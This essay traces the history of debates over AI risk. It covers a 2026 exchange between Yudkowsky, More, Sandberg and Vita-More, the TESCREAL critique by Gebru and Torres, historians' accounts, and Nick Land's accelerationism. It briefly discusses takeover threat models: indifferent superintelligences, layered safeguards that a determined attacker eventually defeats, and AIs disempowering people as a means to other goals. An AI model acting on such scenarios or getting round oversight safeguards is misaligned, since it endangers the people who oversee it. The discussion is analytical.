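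More replied that people also had to consider the harm of not building AI, since everyone alive was dying of ageing and AI might help. He thought that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. He also could not see why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much like an AI with one such goal. He said that Bill Gates wants many things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This answers part of More's objection, because the AIs need not agree with one another as long as none of them cares about people, but it does not show that none of them will care.

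Sandberg thought that nobody could prove a complicated mind safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If each of five safeguards misses one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in 100,000 gets through. But after 100,000 attacks the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 63%, and a clever attacker will look for attacks that every safeguard misses. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and asked how many layers people could build before then. His more immediate worry was malicious people using AI to make biological weapons.

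Vita-More wanted people and machines to make concessions to each other. She argued that an AI able to express preferences might deserve some consideration whether or not it was conscious, and that people stop trading with anyone who takes every dime. She asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that ignored a ban. He imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody would build superintelligence, North Korea breaking the agreement, and the two powers bombing its data centres with conventional weapons. According to Mindplex, he would call even a resulting war a success if humanity survived. Sandberg also took treaties seriously, but pointed out that AI was becoming smaller and more efficient, which made it harder to monitor than the large plants that enrich uranium.

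Still, none of the four wanted humanity to end, thought superintelligence impossible, or objected in principle to changing the human mind. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky said, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." Vita-More said, "We're not aligned," though she described them all as good people who had known each other for decades.

Yudkowsky and Sandberg also found a route to superintelligence that both could imagine working. Sandberg had long favoured emulating human brains on computers. Yudkowsky suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people might change one member of the group, watch what happened, and continue carefully. He argued that many humans start out friendly, and that people can judge whether a human is still friendly after being made cleverer, in a way they cannot judge an AI. He had been less hopeful in 1999,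 when he told den Otter that uploaded humans were very unlikely to turn out friendly if AIs did not.

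## Does a common origin make optimists and worriers one ideology?

In January 2026, Yudkowsky told his old friends that their disagreement with him was about facts, not values. That is close to the view of two of his harshest critics: Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the movement and now attacks it. Both hold that optimists and worriers want much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely people are to live to see it.

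They call this outlook TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's hope that people will merge with their technology, spread through space and one day re-engineer space and time. Rationalism is the movement that grew up around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics. Torres coined the acronym during the drafting of a joint paper, to avoid repeated explanations that Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, wrote about the Singularity and helped found longtermism.

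### What Gebru and Torres argue

Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they drew on writings by leading figures in the race for AGI, journalists' investigations of money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven movements have overlapping members and a common ancestry, expect either paradise or doom, share discriminatory attitudes (especially about IQ), and have great influence through a few very rich supporters.

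Torres traces the ancestry back past the Extropians to eugenics. They distinguish two waves of it in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Gebru. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population over many generations by controlling who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres regards modern transhumanism as a continuation of this tradition and the Extropians as its first organised movement. Torres writes in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the term, that everything else in the bundle is "downstream from Extropianism".

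Gebru and Torres call the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and they do not treat people who warn of extinction as opponents of the race to build AGI. They argue that a company that describes AGI as a safety problem can present itself as humanity's protector while it releases unsafe products, gathers power and draws attention away from people its systems already harm. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest. Ethan Zuckerman, who finds the acronym TESCREAL useful, wrote in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* that both camps sincerely believe their proposals could affect the future of countless people.

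One of the paper's main arguments would be equally sound or unsound if no eugenicist had ever been a transhumanist. Engineers can test a system with a specific application by checking whether it does that job. But according to the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

The historical argument is most convincing when it allows for plenty of disagreement. In that form, the claim is that the people who built the AI companies and the people who warn against them learned from the same few writers to see superintelligence as the way to a posthuman future, and that they argue about the risk without questioning that goal. This combines claims about who knew whom, what they assumed and what they wanted, and the evidence for each is quite different.

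### Did they share people?

AI optimists and worriers clearly belonged to the same community in the early years. Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky argued on the same mailing list, and the Singularity Institute's conference helped DeepMind find its first investor.

Torres's account of a common origin is weaker for the later movements. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), they suggest seeing effective altruism as what happened when rationalists turned to ethics. But GiveWell, one of effective altruism's main sources, opened in 2007 to compare charities, two years before LessWrong. The two communities later grew closer, but effective altruism did not simply come out of rationalism. Torres's better reason for including effective altruism is that longtermism developed within it.

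It is also unclear who counts as a member. Early in the same essay, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it is anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Someone who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets meets the later definition, even if she thinks uploading is nonsense. In the defence of the acronym, Torres added a requirement that a TESCREAList must believe people ought to create a posthuman species, while noting that Gebru may see this differently. This definition is much better, and it means that a list of someone's friends, employers or donors is not enough to establish membership.

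Jaiswal lists both Tallinn and Andreessen among the billionaires who have supported the bundle or its vision of the future, although they took opposite sides in the 2023 quarrel.

The charge of discrimination rests partly on the Extropians' own archive. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list a message in which he claimed black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres found the message, and Bostrom apologised and repudiated it in January 2023. Torres objects that Bostrom did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Torres also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself. Bostrom added in the paper that IQ scores had been rising and that other developments would make the issue moot long before evolution could have much effect.

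The 1996 message is evidence about Bostrom and about what one subscriber thought he could post. It does not show how common such views were, because Torres was looking for offensive statements, and a search for one kind of message will exaggerate its share. The same is true of a search for warnings about AI on that list. The message also does not connect racism with the fear of AI. Minsky's machine that kills people to finish a proof would be equally dangerous whether or not the people who worried about it were racist.

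### Did they share premises?

Brennan, a critic of Gebru and Torres, supports them on this point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, comparing Yudkowsky and Andreessen to a Democrat and a Republican. A medieval peasant who heard American politicians quarrel would notice how much they agree on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. The Extropians already shared most of these assumptions. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out such assumptions to confused outsiders.

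Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part. Effective altruists often accept that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R. U. Sirius, a writer who interviewed Torres, says the bundle might be called a "memeplex", a set of ideas that spread together. This is a weaker word than "ideology", since people can pick up some of these ideas and leave the rest.

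Longtermism is a good test of whether optimists and worriers share one ideology. Torres calls it a major reason for the alarm about AGI, because longtermists think the worst thing about extinction is that trillions of future people would never be born. But with eight billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among the living, so a worrier who gives that estimate can make his case without counting future generations. If the risk is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, which many other causes exceed, and only the trillions of future people can justify putting AI first.

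Some people seem to worry about AI because of a tiny chance of disaster, and others because they think disaster is likely or near. In the conversation with Torres, Gebru recalled someone telling her more than ten years earlier that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made it the most important problem, because so many people would live in the future. Brennan answers that no significant number of people arrange their lives around such tiny odds, and that most people worried about AI expect it well before 2100. Brennan's description fits Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

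Brennan concludes that the dispute between Torres and the longtermists is mostly about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that a longtermist who thought nothing was more dangerous than climate change should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists prioritise AI over climate change because they think AI is more likely to kill everyone, which Torres doesn't believe.

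### How historians describe the differences

Academic historians have found more variety in transhumanism than the acronym suggests. Taillandier (2021), in *Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence through mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards, and placed them in the political thought of their time. She found three conceptions of the posthuman future:

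| Future | What brings it about | An example from these circles |
|---|---|---|
| Promethean | Individuals with unlimited liberty to remake themselves through technology | More's ideal of self-transformation |
| Spontaneous | Markets, which put scattered knowledge in order | The free-market principle of Spontaneous Order in More's 1995 text |
| Scalar | A rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term | Bostrom's sum of future lives in "Astronomical Waste" |

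The examples are not Taillandier's, but they show that a single author could hold two of these conceptions at once. She thinks all three are recognisably liberal and share an interest in a superior, "cosmic" human destiny, which supports Gebru and Torres. But she finds that they partly conflict over who or what makes history. Someone who trusts the market to find the best course has little reason to want anyone to add up the interests of everyone who will live in the next billion years and act on the total.

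In a second text from the same year, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of the posthuman future. In the libertarian version, change is revolutionary. In the liberal one, the ethical use of enhancement brings gradual improvement. In the conservative one, the aim is to protect intelligence and civilisation from existential risk. "Conservative" suits much of the worriers' programme, which aims above all to avoid losing something. Yudkowsky moved from the revolutionary version to the conservative one.

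Taillandier and the political theorist Duncan Bell have also written a study of transhumanist ideas about world order since the First World War. Over that longer period, transhumanist politics looks even less uniform. J. D. Bernal, a British physicist who in 1929 imagined people replacing their bodies with machinery and settling in space, was a communist who believed in planned science, whereas More put Hayek's markets at the centre of the same hope. If Bernal and More share an ideology, it doesn't settle who should own the machines or be in charge.

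The same disagreement continues today. In 2019 Bostrom discussed how a civilisation might protect itself if some new technology let almost anyone destroy it. In one possibility he described, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials would monitor the feeds and could send the police. Max More has opposed this kind of central control since the 1990s.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, cites the freedom tags as an example of how speculation can encourage authoritarian politics. He identifies a "techno-utopian complex" of three beliefs: transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being across all places and times). His paper is a critical overview of speculation about AI, and it adds little about the Extropians beyond Bostrom's 1996 message. It also misses the worriers' central argument.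 Grba takes Bostrom to assume that any intelligent machine will aim to dominate, and objects that software would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom worries that a machine might disempower people as a means to some other purpose, even a mundane one.

### Did they share aims?

The best evidence that optimists and worriers shared an ideology comes from the worriers themselves. According to Torres, Yudkowsky was asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. He replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there’s still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cared only about the people now alive would not have answered like that. Yudkowsky and More also still share the old hope of ending ageing. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as finding the future visions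 of effective altruists and effective accelerationists "more or less identical".

How similar the optimists and worriers look depends on how closely one examines them. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* opens with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley. Eli wants a superintelligence with human values that will let living people upload their minds. Bill thinks the machines can replace humanity as long as they are conscious. Daniel would let them choose their own values, and Michael would not object if they began by slaughtering every human on Earth. Torres calls these differences relatively small variations on one vision. But Eli wants to live forever, and Michael's plan is the catastrophe he is trying to prevent. The guests may all want to spread through the galaxies, but a description that treats human survival as a detail leaves out what they disagree about.

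Torres also writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't say so because the belief seems too obvious to mention, just as people don't announce that the Earth is round. That may be true of some. But if both declaring the belief and staying silent count as evidence of it, nothing a person says or omits could show that he doesn't hold it.

In a 2023 paper for the University of Antwerp, the social scientist Mollie Gleiberman argued that effective altruism had two messages from the beginning. In her account, the public and new recruits heard about global poverty, while the core community concentrated on the older transhumanist agenda of Bostrom and Yudkowsky under the more respectable names of AI safety and existential risk.

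The Institute's tax returns partly support her account, since they still mentioned building a superintelligence in 2015, but they also show that the Institute hid very little. GiveWell's history fits her account less well. If its founders had shared the agenda from the start, Karnofsky probably wouldn't have published a long critique of the Institute in 2012. He seems to have changed his mind slowly and in public, after hearing the arguments. People who had only recast their aim should also still be acting on it, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence is unlikely to bring about a posthuman future soon. Yudkowsky, who supports such a ban, may still want that future, but he is prepared to wait for it.

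In the summer of 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a transhumanist who had spoken at the second Summit, replied to Torres and Gebru. They compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored a long tradition of left-wing hopes for technology. Hughes belongs to that tradition, as a social democrat who wants governments to regulate human enhancement and make it available to everyone. The comparison with a conspiracy theory is too harsh, since Gebru and Torres mostly describe public writings and open friendships, and they grant that not everyone working on AGI subscribes to the bundle. But Hughes's politics are hard to fit into an ideology whose core, according to Torres, is "a libertarian version of transhumanism".

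Sorting people by the policies they support gives another grouping. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan points out that making countries obey it would presumably require some threat of force. Yudkowsky also asks for a halt, and says openly that it would need such a threat. He is therefore closer to Torres on what governments should do this year, even though his hopes for the distant future are closer to Andreessen's.

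### What an origin can show

Torres defends the acronym partly by arguing that nobody can explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. Even if that is true, it does not make them one ideology. Nobody can explain the Reformation without mentioning both Luther and the Pope. The two sides shared an origin, a scripture and a hope of heaven, and it makes sense to call them one religion for some purposes, but a historian who always did so would have trouble explaining the wars between them.

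A common origin proves even less about whether a belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept it because of how benzene behaves. In Truthdig's account, atheists invented transhumanism as a new religion because they missed the meaning and hope of the old one. That may be true of some of them, but their motives don't determine whether a machine can improve its own design or whether its makers can give it a good goal.

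Origins do matter for how much weight to give to agreement. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is very dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an expert is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning triples the odds to 3 to 9, which makes the chance 25%. Ten experts who reached their opinions independently multiply the odds by

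3¹⁰ = 59,049

and bring them to 6,561 to 1, close to certainty. But if nine of the ten are only repeating what they learned from the first, the chance is still 25%. And if the first would have raised the alarm whatever the evidence, it stays at 10%. It does not fall to zero.

Gebru and Torres have a point against anyone who treats the number of people predicting superintelligence as evidence that it is coming. When those people come from one small circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and this applies equally to optimists and worriers. The remedy is to look for people who came to the question independently.

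### Worriers from mainstream machine learning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some signatories, such as Legg and Hassabis, had obvious ties to the old circles. But the first two signatories listed, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were professors in Toronto and Montreal who had spent decades developing neural networks and had no known connection with the Extropians or SL4.

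Hinton's reasons came largely from his own field. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. In 2023 he said he had begun to see digital computers as a better form of intelligence than brains, because copies of one model can learn different things and then share them directly. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits between people, while copies of a large model can exchange changes to a trillion connections. Bengio had known of the worry for years without taking it very seriously, and changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

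Hinton and Bengio share some premises with the Extropians, above all that machines can exceed human minds. But they can fear extinction without hoping for a posthuman paradise, so their warning is no reason to call them TESCREALists under Torres's stricter definition. It might be hard to exclude them under the looser one, because Hinton taught Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and similar links connect nearly everybody in AI.

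They are not fully independent either. By 2023 Bostrom's book had been on sale for nine years. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the physicist Stephen Hawking was warning of the danger in 2014, together with Tegmark, who had spoken at a Singularity Summit. Anyone who took up the question later could have met arguments that had passed through the mailing lists, even without knowing it.

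Older examples avoid this problem. In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want. His warning contains most of the case for Friendly AI, a term Yudkowsky coined 40 years later. Vinge got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, who had worked with Turing during the war. The Extropians inherited both the fear and the hope, so at least this part of the bundle did not originate with them.

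### Nick Land's road to acceleration

The optimists also have an outsider, Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in England until 1998. He and the writer Sadie Plant were at the centre of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of students and theorists that formed there in 1995. The group mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk novels and electronic dance music. They especially read Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had suggested in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) that the way to deal with capitalism might be to push its processes further.

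In "Machinic Desire", published in 1993, the same year as Vinge's paper, Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In his account, markets and machines are parts of one process that uses people up as material. Critics later named this way of thinking accelerationism.

Land shared the Extropians' enthusiasm for runaway technology but almost none of their reasons. Max More wanted people to live indefinitely and transform themselves, while Land expected nothing human to survive and wrote about this with relish. A shared origin cannot explain why both wanted to speed up technology. Land was writing about a "technocapital singularity" by 1994, so his circle may have picked up a word or two from the same science fiction, but his argument came from elsewhere.

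The two lines met in 2013, when Land attacked the orthogonality thesis on his blog. He argued that only the drives a mind has as means to other goals, such as getting more intelligence, ever become ends in themselves, so a superintelligence would not stay devoted to making paperclips. The young Yudkowsky had also thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would outgrow a stupid goal, but he had expected such a mind to be good to people.

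Today's accelerationists have borrowed from both sources. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and listed him among his patron saints, along with Kurzweil, who hopes to live forever. Torres's Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* treats the new movement mainly as the rival of cautious longtermists, who fear that a badly designed AGI would ruin a future full of conscious beings. This describes the quarrel well, but an account of the accelerationists' origins also has to include the philosophy department at Warwick, where Land taught. When Gebru suggested in 2023 that the acronym TESCREAL might have to include the accelerationists, Torres agreed that it might need to become "even clunkier".
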